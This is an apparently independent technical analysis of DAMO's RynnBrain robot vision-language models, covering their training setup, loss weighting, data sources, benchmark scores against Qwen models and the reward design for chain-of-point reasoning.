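To prevent this, DAMO's software estimates the length of every sample in the batch, sorts the samples from longest to shortest, and gives each one to the GPU with the smallest total so far. For example, suppose two GPUs share six samples of 10,000, 7,000, 1,000, 4,000, 3,000 and 1,000 tokens. If the first GPU gets the first three and the second gets the rest, their totals are 18,000 and 8,000. DAMO's method gives each GPU 13,000 tokens, so the step takes roughly 28% less time.

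Equal token totals can still take different amounts of time to process, because the computation attention needs grows faster than the length of a sequence. One sample of 10,000 tokens, for example, takes more computation than ten samples of 1,000. The method is therefore an approximation, but it's fast enough to run while the GPUs process the previous batch.

Training the larger models also takes a lot of memory. AdamW keeps two running averages for each parameter, usually along with a more precise copy of the parameter. At four bytes each, these values take up 108 GB for the 9 billion parameters of RynnBrain-8B. DAMO used ZeRO to divide them among the GPUs. For the 30B-A3B, it also divided the gradients (the calculated directions of change) and split the experts between pairs of GPUs.

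### How averaging changes the weight of an answer

After this redistribution, the GPUs hold different numbers of samples and tokens. To average the loss over all tokens in the batch, each GPU would need to know the total number of tokens on all the others, which requires an extra round of communication. DAMO avoided it by first averaging the loss within each sample and then averaging over the samples. With *b* samples in the batch, *sⱼ* tokens in sample *j* and a loss of *lⱼₖ* at token *k*, the formula becomes

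ℒ = (1/*b*) Σⱼ (1/*sⱼ*) Σₖ *lⱼₖ*

The value of *b* is fixed in advance, so no GPU has to request it from the others. Dang and colleagues present this as an efficiency measure and report that load balancing and the new average together doubled training efficiency. But the new average also affects what the model learns most from.

Consider a batch with only two samples, a coordinate answer of 20 tokens and a caption of 500.

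| | Coordinate answer | Caption |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the whole answer, average over tokens | 20/520, or 3.8% | 500/520, or 96.2% |
| Weight of the whole answer, average over samples | 50% | 50% |
| Weight of one token, average over tokens | 1/520 | 1/520 |
| Weight of one token, average over samples | 1/40 | 1/1,000 |

DAMO's formula gives the coordinate answer 13 times the weight it would have in an average over tokens. Each digit in a coordinate has 25 times the weight of a word in the caption.

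The effect on the full mixture could be large. Suppose, for illustration, that answers average 300 tokens in the general data, 60 in planning and 20 in the other two categories. Localization would then have 8% of the weight with an average over tokens, but it has 37% with DAMO's average, the same as its share of the samples. DAMO's formula gives tasks with short answers more weight than an average over tokens would, and most of the tasks that set RynnBrain apart from Qwen3-VL have short answers.

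This weighting may be one reason RynnBrain is good at locating things, but it could also have drawbacks. A one-letter answer to a multiple-choice question counts as much as an entire caption, so an error in a short label does more harm, and the model is trained relatively less on writing long descriptions. Dang and colleagues say the method keeps training stable, but they publish no comparison of the two averages on any task, so readers can't separate the gain from DAMO's data from the gain from the weighting.

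Dang and colleagues define *sⱼ* ambiguously as the length of the sequence. It most likely counts only the tokens that contribute to the loss. If it also counted picture tokens, a 20-token answer about a 12,000-token video would get about 1/38 the weight of the same answer about a single 300-token picture, and the scarce video samples would count for even less.

### What RynnBrain 1.1 added

For the 1.1 models, DAMO kept the training method, including the load balancing and the average over samples. It also kept the learning rates and batch sizes, using the earlier 8B model's settings for the 9B and 122B-A10B models. Li and colleagues list the new data sources but give no sample counts for the mixture as a whole.

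Much of the new training data concerns the positions of objects in three dimensions. WildDet3D supplies about 103,000 photographs in which people checked the boxes around objects, and 896,000 in which software selected them. They cover around 12,000 categories of object, but the distances are estimated from single photographs and contain errors. DAMO combined them with 1.85 million computer-generated pictures from FoundationPose. These show only 928 objects, with about 2,000 views of each, but their boxes are exact because the software that drew the pictures also set the objects' positions.

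For contact points, DAMO assembled 2.6 million samples from five grasping datasets. Many of the original grasps exist only in a simulator, so DAMO rendered pictures of them with a virtual camera. Its software keeps only views that show the whole object at a reasonable size with the grip visible, then projects the grip into the picture as a point and an angle. Without this filter, the model would have to guess the position of the grip in some samples, such as one on the far side of a mug.

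DAMO also added public data for reading text, finding areas and drawing trajectories, and a set of robot recordings called Galaxea. Those recordings had labels for the individual steps but no overall instruction, so DAMO used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to write one from those labels.

Most of these additions rely on simulation or on other models, which makes them easy to scale, but they do little to relieve the shortage of video. Li and colleagues describe no new human-labelled segments for areas, affordance points or trajectories, and the data for contact points and 3D boxes consists of single images.

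### What others can download

Besides RynnBrain-Bench and most of the weights, DAMO released its training and inference frameworks as open source, according to Dang and colleagues. Liu calls the training system, RynnScale, "proprietary", but that may just mean DAMO developed it in-house.

DAMO does not appear to have released its own training data. In late July 2026, the Hugging Face page for Li and colleagues' report linked to three models and no datasets. A dataset could be online without a link from that page, but DAMO had not promised to release the data.

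An outside team could collect most of the other 15 million samples and make new object and distance questions from its own videos. The human labels would be harder to replace, especially those for the 85,324 text clips and the video segments. Outsiders also can't check how closely DAMO's training videos resemble its benchmark videos.

Training Qwen3-VL on the public samples alone, with DAMO's code and tags, would still be a useful experiment. If the resulting model performed nearly as well as RynnBrain, the format and the public data would explain most of RynnBrain's improvement over Qwen3-VL. A second run with the loss averaged over tokens would show how much the loss weighting contributes.

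## Does it understand and locate things better than Qwen3-VL?

In DAMO's own tests, RynnBrain-8B beats Qwen3-VL-8B at most tasks involving space, first-person video or pointing, and roughly matches it on general images and video. It wins 21 of the 28 tests that Dang and colleagues report, ties one and loses six. It is hard to tell how much of this lead comes from better understanding, because many of the tests resemble DAMO's training data or require its answer format. In one outside test of grounding, RynnBrain-8B scored lower than Qwen3-VL-2B, a model a quarter of its size.

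### The February models against their bases

| Test | Subject | RynnBrain-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | RynnBrain-30B-A3B | Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | Distances, sizes and counts in indoor video | 71.0 | 60.3 | 74.5 | 65.8 |
| RoboSpatial | Spatial relations and free space | 73.1 | 58.2 | 70.0 | 55.4 |
| MindCube | The layout of a scene from a few views | 56.6 | 36.0 | 63.4 | 39.0 |
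| ERQA | Reasoning for robots, multiple choice | 46.8 | 44.8 | 46.3 | 43.0 |
| RefSpatial-Bench | Pointing to a place described by its surroundings | 59.2 | 53.4 | 59.2 | 53.1 |
| EgoTextVQA (indoor) | Text in first-person video | 31.6 | 38.9 | 34.6 | 41.3 |
| RealWorldQA | Everyday photographs | 67.3 | 71.5 | 69.7 | 73.7 |
| ChartQA | Charts | 86.5 | 89.6 | 88.3 | 83.7 |

DAMO's training greatly improved results on spatial questions at both sizes, and lowered the average over the eight general tests by only 0.8 points at 8B and 0.4 at 30B-A3B. The drop of about four points on RealWorldQA is more worrying than the one on ChartQA, because it appears at both sizes and a household robot needs to understand everyday scenes more than charts.

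RynnBrain's lower score on EgoTextVQA is surprising, since DAMO made almost a million training samples about text in first-person video. The prompt may be part of the reason, because it calls for an answer "as detailed as possible", while most of DAMO's text samples have short answers. DAMO also averages the training loss in a way that gives short answers extra weight. RynnBrain may therefore read the text correctly but write too little for the judge to give it a high score. Comparing its answers with the text in the video would show whether this is the cause.

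Dang and colleagues don't include Qwen3-VL-2B in their main comparison, but the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* gives its scores on two of the tests. RynnBrain-2B scores 70.5 on VSI-Bench, compared with 53.9 for Qwen3-VL-2B, and 52.7 on RefSpatial-Bench, compared with 30.3. These gains are much larger than those at 8B, on tests where the small Qwen model had the most room to improve. The two teams may have used different settings, but the scores they report for the 8B and 30B-A3B Qwen3-VL models on these tests differ by less than three points.

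Some of the smaller gains could be chance. *EPIC-Bench* (Shan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) lists the sizes of several of these tests, including 200 questions for RefSpatial-Bench, 350 for RoboSpatial and 400 for ERQA. RynnBrain-8B's 5.8-point lead on RefSpatial-Bench is therefore about 12 questions. If we treat each question as right or wrong and the two models' errors as independent, the standard error of the difference is about five points. The two-point lead on ERQA is eight questions, which could easily be chance too. The 15-point gain on RoboSpatial is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

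DAMO normally has the model take the most likely token at each step, but it turned on random sampling for ERQA, RoboSpatial and ShareRobot after noticing that this could improve results. Choosing a setting by its effect on a test can raise the score slightly without improving the model.

### What RynnBrain-Bench measures

DAMO built RynnBrain-Bench because existing tests rarely require a model to both find something in a video and mark its exact position. It has 12,000 open-ended questions about 3,616 clips of household video and covers 21 abilities in four parts: object cognition, spatial cognition, grounding and pointing.

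Object cognition covers nine properties, such as colour, material and function, as well as counting. The question identifies the object by a frame number and a box, and the model answers in words. OpenAI's GPT-4o then marks the answer as wrong (0) or right (1) for some questions, and gives partial credit in steps of 0.2 for others.

Spatial cognition includes questions with numerical answers, which DAMO scores by mean relative accuracy. In VSI-Bench's version of this measure, an answer's percentage error is compared with ten tolerances, from 50% down to 5%, and the score is the share it meets. Suppose two objects are 1.02 metres apart and the model answers 1.22. The error is just under 20%, so the answer meets the seven tolerances from 50% to 20% and scores 0.7.

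Grounding is stricter. The model has to choose a valid frame and draw a box whose IoU with the annotated one exceeds 0.5, and anything worse scores zero. A box of the right size can be off sideways by up to a third of its width and still pass.

The pointing part has three measures, all of which give zero for a frame without a valid annotation. On the measure for areas, a model scores 0.67 if it marks three places on a table and one of them is on a plate outside the annotated polygon.

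For trajectories, DAMO uses the discrete Fréchet distance. A common way to picture it is a person and a dog walking along two paths, joined by a lead. Either can wait for the other but neither can turn back, and the distance is the shortest lead that lets both reach the end. If the predicted points are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, and the annotated points are *g*₁, *g*₂ and so on, the computer works through the pairs with

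*c*(*i*, *j*) = max( |*pᵢ* − *gⱼ*|, min( *c*(*i*−1, *j*), *c*(*i*, *j*−1), *c*(*i*−1, *j*−1) ) )

Here *c*(*i*, *j*) is the shortest lead that gets the walkers to points *i* and *j*. The calculation starts with *c*(1, 1), the distance between the two starting points. With both sides of the picture scaled to 1, take these short paths:

- Predicted: (0.1, 0.5), (0.3, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5)
- Annotated: (0.1, 0.5), (0.3, 0.6), (0.5, 0.5)

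The first and last points coincide and the middle ones are 0.1 apart. Moving along both paths in step gives *c*(1, 1) = 0, *c*(2, 2) = 0.1 and *c*(3, 3) = 0.1, so the distance is 0.1. If the model draws the same path backwards, the starting points are 0.4 apart and the distance becomes 0.4. The measure therefore depends on direction, which matters if the instruction is to open a drawer rather than close it. It also depends on the largest gap along the path, so one stray point can give an otherwise good prediction a large distance.

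To compare trajectories, DAMO places 15 evenly spaced points along each path and converts the distance *D* between the paths into a score of exp(−λ*D*), but it doesn't publish the value of λ. RynnBrain-8B scored 64.5 on trajectories, only 1.1 points above Qwen3-VL-8B's 63.4, despite training on half a million trajectory samples. The 30B-A3B model improved more, from 61.2 to 66.8.

### Why 90.4 and 82.9 are further apart than they look

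Affordance scores also use exponential decay. With both sides of the picture scaled to 1 and an average distance *d* from the predicted points to the nearest annotated ones, the score is

score = exp(−*d*)

RynnBrain-8B scored 90.4 and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 82.9, a difference of 7.5 points. If both models always chose a valid frame, these scores correspond to typical errors of −ln 0.904 ≈ 0.10 and −ln 0.829 ≈ 0.19, so Qwen3-VL-8B's error would be almost twice as large.

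The formula compresses differences because the lowest score for a point in a valid frame is 24, given when the point is in the opposite corner from the target, 1.41 away. A program that always pointed to the centre would score about 69 if the targets were spread evenly over the picture, and more if they clustered near the middle, as they often do when someone films what they are looking at. Most of the useful range therefore lies between about 70 and 100.

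An error of 0.10 would be too large for many tasks. In a view two metres wide, it is 20 centimetres, enough to miss a door handle. But the real errors may be smaller, because choosing a wrong frame scores zero and lowers the average. Suppose both models were off by only 0.05 whenever they chose a valid frame. RynnBrain would score 90.4 if it chose a valid frame about 95% of the time, and Qwen3-VL would score 82.9 if it did so about 87% of the time, so the entire difference would come from choosing frames. Separate figures for the share of valid frames and the error within them would show whether this is the case.

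### How close the tests are to the training data

RynnBrain-Bench uses DAMO's own indoor videos, and models wrote the questions and people checked them, as with the training data. Dang and colleagues describe several rounds of cross-checking, but don't say whether the test clips come from different homes than the training clips. Even if every clip is new, RynnBrain was trained on this kind of video and question.

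The average difference between RynnBrain and Qwen3-VL shrinks as the tests become less similar to this material. The table leaves out ShareRobot-Trajectory because its score is a distance.

| Group of tests | Average gain at 8B | Average gain at 30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Six scores from RynnBrain-Bench | +18.0 | +17.5 |
| 13 outside tests of embodied tasks | +8.1 | +7.4 |
| Eight tests of general vision | −0.8 | −0.4 |

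The outside tests are a better guide to what a new user can expect, though RynnBrain's training data also includes companion datasets for some of them. One is VSI-590K, which has the same two lead authors as VSI-Bench. Others share their names with RefSpatial-Bench, ShareRobot-Affordance, EgoTaskQA and the memory test QAEgo4D. The training data also includes Robo2VLM, the source of Open-X VQA.

Training on such data is normal as long as it contains none of the test questions, but a gain then shows only that a model can learn a kind of question from many examples, not that its spatial understanding has improved in general. At 8B, the average gain is 8.8 points on the six tests with companion data and 7.5 on the other seven, so companion data alone doesn't explain RynnBrain's lead, although most of the gain in the second group comes from three tests, MindCube, RoboSpatial and MMSI (questions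 that require several images).

VSI-Bench is the clearest reason to be cautious about RynnBrain's scores. RynnBrain-2B scores 70.5 on it and Gemini 3 Pro scores 48.8, but on ERQA RynnBrain-2B scores 42.3 and Gemini 3 Pro 70.5. This reversal would be odd if VSI-Bench mainly measured a broad grasp of space, and makes more sense if training on similar questions raises the score a lot.

A model could also learn typical answers. In one example from Dang and colleagues, RynnBrain gives the longest dimension of a door as 192 centimetres. If that is correct, a model that answered 200 for every door without looking would be 4% off and get full marks under mean relative accuracy. Rooms also tend to have one bed and a handful of chairs. Testing the model on VSI-Bench without the video, before and after DAMO's training, would show how much of the gain comes from learning typical answers, but DAMO reports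 no such test.

*GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) compares another robot model with its competitors on a set of embodied vision tests before adding related data to the training mixture. It then reports a final score of 0.5704 with the data added, but explicitly does not treat this as a result on unseen material. Similar before-and-after scores for RynnBrain would separate the effect of VSI-590K from that of DAMO's own spatial questions.

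More generally, neither RynnBrain report includes an experiment that retrains the base model without one type of pretraining data, so the comparisons with Qwen show only the combined effect of the data, the answer format and the loss weighting. They can't show, for instance, how much the million or so samples from reconstructed rooms helped.

### When a zero means a wrong format

Some scores on RynnBrain-Bench are too low to be a fair measure of vision. On grounding, RoboBrain 2.0-32B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored 0.0, and GPT-5.2 scored 11.2. But RoboBrain 2.0-32B scored 76.1 on affordance points in the same benchmark. To score that high, it had to find a valid frame most of the time, so it should be able to draw boxes around at least a few objects.

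A possible explanation is that DAMO's grounding prompt gives the tags to use but not the coordinate scale, while its prompts for areas, affordance points and trajectories specify coordinates from 0 to 1000. Suppose the correct box is (459, 157), (696, 661) on that scale. In a 640 by 480 frame, the same box in pixels is (294, 75), (445, 317). If a model answers in pixels and the scoring software reads the numbers on the 0–1000 scale, the correctly located box scores zero because its right edge is at 445 and the reference box's left edge is at 459, so the two don't overlap.

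Qwen3-VL, which scored 62.8 at 8B and 76.4 at 30B-A3B, is less affected by this problem because it already uses the 0–1000 scale. RynnBrain's lead over Qwen3-VL is therefore more credible than its lead over RoboBrain or Claude. But Qwen3-VL still had to follow an unfamiliar format with frame numbers and tags, which RynnBrain had seen in training.

The object questions have a similar weakness, because a model has to work out what a tag with "frame 5" and four numbers refers to before it can name an object's material. Qwen3-VL-8B scored only 41.8 on these questions, even though a strong VLM should identify properties such as colour and material fairly easily. RynnBrain-8B scored 71.2. DAMO could test the effect of the notation by drawing the box on the frame and asking both models again. If Qwen3-VL's score rose sharply, much of the 29-point difference would come from the notation.

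Scores can also change a lot for reasons DAMO doesn't explain. Gemini 3 Pro scored 44.6 on the object questions in the February report and 58.4 in the RynnBrain 1.1 report, while RynnBrain-8B scored 71.2 in both. Gemini's spatial score also rose, from 29.0 to 38.5. Google may have updated the model, or DAMO may have changed the prompt, the judge or the way it read the answers. Gemini's rise of nearly 14 points on the object questions is larger than most of RynnBrain's gains on outside tests.

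### RynnBrain 1.1 against Qwen3.5

Li and colleagues compare all three RynnBrain 1.1 models with Qwen3.5 models of the same size, whereas the February comparison left out Qwen3-VL-2B.

| Test | 1.1-2B | Qwen3.5-2B | 1.1-9B | Qwen3.5-9B | 1.1-122B-A10B | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 72.9 | 44.1 | 74.9 | 61.0 | 75.0 | 66.6 |
| MMSI | 40.5 | 28.3 | 47.0 | 13.4 | 52.0 | 9.2 |
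| MindCube | 61.7 | 37.5 | 86.9 | 33.1 | 89.6 | 30.8 |
| ERQA | 42.3 | 33.0 | 47.5 | 41.5 | 54.3 | 62.0 |
| EmbSpatial | 73.9 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 83.0 | 83.7 | 80.5 |
| RefSpatial-Bench | 58.5 | 30.0 | 67.2 | 37.3 | 79.1 | 69.3 |

The largest model beats Gemini 3 Pro on three of these tests, scoring 75.0 to 48.8 on VSI-Bench, 52.0 to 49.2 on MMSI and 79.1 to 65.5 on RefSpatial-Bench. On ERQA, however, it is 16 points behind Gemini 3 Pro's 70.5.

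The 122B RynnBrain 1.1 model also scores 7.7 points lower on ERQA than the Qwen3.5 model it started from, while the 2B and 9B models score 9.3 and 6.0 points higher than their bases. ERQA has 400 questions, so the 122B model's deficit is about 31 answers, or a little over two standard errors, and is probably real. DAMO's training mixture has no companion set for ERQA. These results suggest that DAMO's training helps a small model with robot reasoning but can weaken a large one that already reasons well.

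On VSI-Bench, RynnBrain's lead over Qwen3.5 also shrinks with size, from 28.8 points at 2B to 13.9 at the middle size and 8.4 at 122B. RynnBrain gains only 2.1 points from 2B to 122B, while Qwen3.5 gains 22.5. DAMO's training therefore helps models small enough to run on a robot more than large models that run on a server.

The new generation does worse on some tests. On EmbSpatial, the 2B model's score fell from 79.6 in the February version to 73.9 in 1.1. On the yes-or-no part of RoboSpatial, where guessing gives about 50, the February 8B scored 80.0 and the new 9B scored 68.0. If the new 2B's RoboSpatial figures all come from the same run, at least one must be wrong, because the overall score of 62.1 is higher than the scores for both parts, 59.6 and 60.4.

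Li and colleagues leave out the eight general tests and EgoTextVQA, so DAMO's results don't show whether RynnBrain 1.1 kept Qwen3.5's general abilities or reversed the February models' declines on everyday photographs and text in video.

### Does plain Qwen3.5 really get worse with size?

Li and colleagues report that, on what they call reasoning-intensive tasks, RynnBrain 1.1's average score rises by 38.6% from the smallest to the largest model, while Qwen3.5's falls by 39.2%. They conclude that larger general models don't develop this kind of reasoning without embodied training first. They suggest that a large model's learned language patterns may override its visual input.

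These percentages match the averages of just two tests, MMSI and MindCube.

| Average of MMSI and MindCube | 2B | 122B-A10B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RynnBrain 1.1 | 51.1 | 70.8 | +38.6% |
| Qwen3.5 | 32.9 | 20.0 | −39.2% |

Qwen3.5's 9.2 on MMSI is the main problem. If each question has four options, blind guessing scores about 25%, and would almost never score below 15% even on a test of only 200 questions. To score 9.2% while answering every question, the model would have to avoid the correct option far more often than chance. Relying on language habits would cause mistakes, but is unlikely to make it choose wrong options so consistently.

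More likely, the scoring software couldn't read many of the answers. If Qwen3.5 had guessed every answer and the software could read 37% of them, the score would be 0.37 × 25, or about 9.2. DAMO's published MMSI prompt from February contains only the question, without the request for an option letter that DAMO adds on ERQA and several other tests. A model that writes out its reasoning first could reach its length limit before it answers, or give the answer in a form the software doesn't recognise. RynnBrain would avoid this because its training includes many multiple-choice questions with short answers.

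The MindCube scores show similar signs. In the report on RynnBrain 1.1, GPT 5.4 scores 10.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 21.0, both in DAMO's own runs. In the February report, the older GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 score 61.7 and 58.3, and DAMO doesn't mark those figures as its own. A problem with prompts or answer formats is a more plausible explanation for the drop than both companies' newer models losing most of this ability.

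On other tests, Qwen3.5 improves with size, from 44.1 to 66.6 on VSI-Bench, the main video test in the comparison, and from 33.0 to 62.0 on ERQA. This contradicts the broad claim that spatial reasoning gets worse in larger general models. The evidence does support the narrower conclusion that RynnBrain 1.1 improves with size on MMSI and MindCube. Publishing the raw answers, or counting how many the software failed to read, would show whether Qwen3.5 still declines once those failures are accounted for.

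Li and colleagues also find that the smallest RynnBrain 1.1 locates things better than the largest Qwen3.5. Most of RynnBrain-Bench's location scores support this, but results on outside tests do not. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B scores 69.3 on RefSpatial-Bench, against 58.5 for RynnBrain 1.1-2B, and the two are nearly level on the pointing part of RoboSpatial, at 59.8 and 59.6.

### Tests by other groups

The most direct outside evidence favours Qwen3-VL. Shan and colleagues tested over 80 VLMs on EPIC-Bench, a set of 6,661 examples of grounding for robots in which human annotators outlined the exact pixels of each target. The models had to locate targets from descriptions, find ground a robot can cross, plan paths and mark where to act. RynnBrain-8B averaged 22.34 and RynnBrain-2B 12.05, while Qwen3-VL-2B averaged 32.53 and Qwen3-VL-4B 33.24.

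This is the opposite of DAMO's result, partly because the tests require different kinds of answers. EPIC-Bench scores most answers by their overlap with an outlined region. RynnBrain learned to mark areas and affordances with points, which cover almost no pixels. That is probably why RynnBrain-8B got 0.13 out of 100 on affordance regions and RynnBrain-Plan-8B got 2.12 on finding ground to cross. Neither score reasonably estimates how well the model would choose a handle or a clear patch of floor.

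EPIC-Bench also includes descriptions that fit several objects or none, whereas DAMO's prompt for locating objects in pictures asks for a single box. Suppose a picture has three red cups of equal size and the instruction is to find all of them. If RynnBrain draws a perfect box around one cup, it covers a third of the target region. It also gets zero for counting where the test requires an exact count. If location and counting have equal weight, it scores 17 out of 100 for an answer that would be perfect under DAMO's format.

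But these differences don't fully explain RynnBrain's low scores. RynnBrain-Plan-8B scored 23.53 on finding objects by basic attributes such as colour and shape, a task for which boxes are suitable. RoboBrain2-32B, another robot model, scored 50.66 and VeBrain scored 33.63. Shan and colleagues find "no clear grounding advantage" for embodied models in general and suggest that some follow instructions less well after specialised training. Several of them also worked on Pelican-VL, a competitor of RynnBrain, but the test doesn't particularly favour Pelican-VL, since its 72B model scored lower than RoboBrain2-32B.

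The result matters to someone choosing a model, even if format accounts for much of it, because a robot's user may well ask for all the cups, or ask whether there is a cup. RynnBrain's ability to locate things seems to depend on prompts close to the ones DAMO trained it on. Qwen3-VL handles a new kind of request better, at least on this test. Repeating EPIC-Bench with DAMO's tags, and scoring points by whether they fall inside the target, would show how much of the result is due to format.

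*ME-Brain-1.0* (2026), a paper on a competing model, reports mixed results for RynnBrain 1.1-9B. RynnBrain scored 89.5 and 81.6 on two parts of RefCOCO, the highest scores in the comparison, so it can clearly draw a good box around a single described object. On VABench-Point, another pointing test, it scored only 20.3, while the best model reached 75.4. That score is hard to reconcile with its 67.2 on RefSpatial-Bench unless the coordinate format affected it. Six other RynnBrain scores in the paper, including those for ERQA, MMSI and MindCube, are identical to DAMO's own, so they were probably copied rather than measured independently.

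Multiple-choice tests avoid most of these problems with coordinates. *AIRIS* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 45 models on 8,000 questions about social situations in first-person video, such as what a person is looking at, what they want and whether a robot should step in. The model sees the video only up to the moment of the question. When it has to locate something, it chooses from boxes the test provides. The researchers work at Tencent, which makes competing robot models.

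| Model | Overall | Selecting the right box | Deciding whether to step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.589 | 0.598 | 0.217 |
| RynnBrain-30B-A3B | 0.544 | 0.596 | 0.245 |
| RynnBrain 1.1-9B | 0.576 | 0.470 | 0.605 |

RynnBrain-30B-A3B selects boxes about as well as Qwen3-VL-32B but does worse overall. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the dense Qwen model uses about ten times as many parameters per token. RynnBrain 1.1-9B is weaker at selecting boxes but much better at deciding when to act. Overall, it comes close to the 32B model despite being less than a third of its size. Among the embodied models in the main comparison, only Tencent's HY-Embodied-VLM-1.0 scored higher, at 0.599.

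These results suggest that RynnBrain 1.1 can handle first-person video well beyond DAMO's household questions. They don't show whether this ability comes from DAMO's training or from Qwen3.5, because the main comparison doesn't include Qwen3.5-9B. The much smaller Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.457. Running Qwen3.5-9B on the same questions would show how much of the remaining difference comes from DAMO's training.

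## Does reasoning with coordinates help?

RynnBrain-CoP-8B writes out its reasoning before answering and gives coordinates for the things it mentions. On DAMO's own tests, it scores about three points higher on average than plain RynnBrain-8B. The gain comes entirely from tasks involving areas and trajectories, and DAMO hasn't separated the effect of the coordinates from that of the extra training. Experiments outside DAMO suggest that coordinates help a model count and keep track of things that are hard to describe, but add little on most other spatial questions.

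### From the sofa to the pillow

In chain-of-point reasoning, the model interrupts a sentence to put the object or area it has just mentioned in square brackets, adds a frame number and coordinates, and then continues the sentence. Dang and colleagues give an example in which the instruction is to lift the patterned pillow on the far left of the sofa.

| Step in the reasoning | Position the model adds |
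|---|---|
| Find the sofa | Frame 7: (940, 939), (559, 612), (806, 808), (530, 681) |
| Find two patterned pillows on it | Frame 7: box from (213, 185) to (480, 489) |
| Choose the pillow on the far left | The same box |
| Decide to grip the main body, because a pillow is soft | None |
| Answer | Frame 7: (347, 369) |

The answer is a point inside the box, halfway across and slightly below the middle. The model may have used the box to place the point, or it may have located the same pillow twice, independently.

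The reasoning mentions two pillows but gives only one box. The box probably surrounds just the left pillow, since a point halfway across a box around both would probably fall between them. If so, the reasoning gives no coordinates for the other pillow, and the model chooses between the two using words alone. The training format may be partly responsible, because it calls for one box per bracketed object, which leaves the second pillow without one.

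The answer can also be inconsistent with the reasoning. In the earlier chopsticks example, the model's reasoning puts the start of the path at the chopsticks, but the path it draws starts beside them.

The reasoning also takes time. In the pillow example, the model repeats the sofa's four points three times and the box's two corners three times, 18 points in total. At about ten tokens each, the points take at least 16 seconds to generate on the onboard computer assumed earlier, not counting words or tags. The answer alone takes about three seconds.

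Other researchers had already described the general method. *Revisiting the Necessity of Lengthy Chain-of-Thought in Vision-centric Reasoning Generalization* (2025) uses the name "grounding CoT" for reasoning that pairs each step with a point, line or region in the image. DAMO's version adds the frame number, so one chain can connect chopsticks in frame 2 with a rack in frame 5.

### Who wrote the reasoning

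DAMO built the examples from its existing training data for areas, affordance points and trajectories. Qwen3-VL-235B, the largest Qwen3-VL model, drafted the reasoning from the instruction and video frames, putting brackets around phrases such as "white flower-patterned wallpaper". An in-house model sorted these phrases into objects and areas. Annotators then reviewed the draft, picked a clear frame for each phrase and marked where the object or area appeared in it.

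DAMO fine-tuned RynnBrain-8B on the resulting data for one pass. It set the language model's learning rate to 0.00001, five times the rate in pretraining, and kept the vision encoder's at 0.000002, the same as before.

The annotators added the coordinates after the draft was complete, so the wording of each step didn't depend on the coordinates before it. A model trained on such examples can learn to attach correct positions to phrases without learning to use those positions in the next step.

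The drafts also teach RynnBrain-CoP-8B how a larger model, with 235 billion parameters, breaks down a household task, and this could improve its answers even without coordinates. A model trained on the unannotated drafts, which contain the same kind of reasoning in words only, would be a good control, but Dang and colleagues don't report one.

### Learning from five answers

After fine-tuning, DAMO used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training makes the better ones more likely. DAMO chose Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same question. An older method, PPO, needs a second network to estimate how good an answer should be. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves memory.

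RynnBrain-CoP writes five answers per question, and a formula gives each one a reward *rᵢ*. The advantage *Aᵢ* then measures how far an answer is above or below the group's average:

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of the five rewards) / standard deviation of the five rewards

DAMO adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose the five answers about the pillow get the rewards below, which have a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.158.

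| Answer | Reward | Difference from the mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | +0.15 | +0.95 |
| B | 0.90 | +0.10 | +0.63 |
| C | 0.85 | +0.05 | +0.32 |
| D | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0.50 | −0.30 | −1.90 |

Training makes A, B and C more likely and E much less likely. D has no direct effect. Only the relative differences count, so rewards of 0.91, 0.90, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.82 would produce the same advantages, even though all five answers are good. If all five rewards are equal, the model learns nothing from the comparison.

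GRPO also limits how far each update can go. Let *ρᵢ* be the probability of answer *i* under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. With DAMO's settings, training maximises the average over the five answers of

min( *ρᵢAᵢ*, clip(*ρᵢ*, 0.8, 1.28) × *Aᵢ* ) − 0.02 × KL

where clip keeps *ρᵢ* between the two limits. Once answer A has become 28% more likely, or answer E 20% less likely, the first term offers no benefit from pushing further. KL measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, so the last term discourages large changes in behaviour.

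DAMO selected 30,000 samples for this stage and went through them ten times, generating five answers per sample each time, for a total of 1.5 million answers. It kept samples on which an earlier fine-tuned model had scored between 40 and 80 out of 100, and some where that model had chosen the wrong frame. Very easy questions tend to teach little because their five answers earn similar rewards, and very hard ones may have unclear or faulty annotations.

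This filter probably removed most of the affordance questions. Plain RynnBrain-8B averages 90.4 on affordance points, well above the cut-off. Under the benchmark's formula, a point in a valid frame scores below 80 only if it misses by more than 22% of the picture's side. The average scores for areas (56.2) and trajectories (64.5) are inside the filter's range, so more of those samples probably passed it.

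### Only the final position earns a reward

DAMO uses a different reward for each task, with coordinates scaled from 0 to 1.

| Task | Reward | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | exp(−λ*D*) | *D* is the Fréchet distance between the predicted and annotated paths |
| Affordance | exp(−λ*D*) | *D* is the average distance between predicted and annotated points, measured in both directions |
| Area | Share of correct points | A point is correct if it falls inside the annotated outline |

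Measuring affordance distances in both directions rewards a model for covering all the annotated points. Suppose annotators marked two handles 0.4 apart and the model points exactly at one. The distance from its point to the nearest handle is 0. The distances from the two handles to its point are 0 and 0.4, which average 0.2. *D* is the mean of 0 and 0.2, or 0.1, and with λ = 1 the reward is 0.90. RynnBrain-Bench measures only from the prediction to the nearest annotation, so the same answer would get the full score there.

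The area reward gives one safe point in the middle of a table the same score as five points spread over it, and the benchmark scores areas the same way. Part of CoP's gain on areas could therefore come from giving fewer, safer points. Dang and colleagues could check this by counting the points in each answer.

None of the three formulas includes the frame number. DAMO presumably gives no reward for an invalid frame, as in the benchmark. Otherwise, the added samples with wrong frames would teach the model little about choosing frames.

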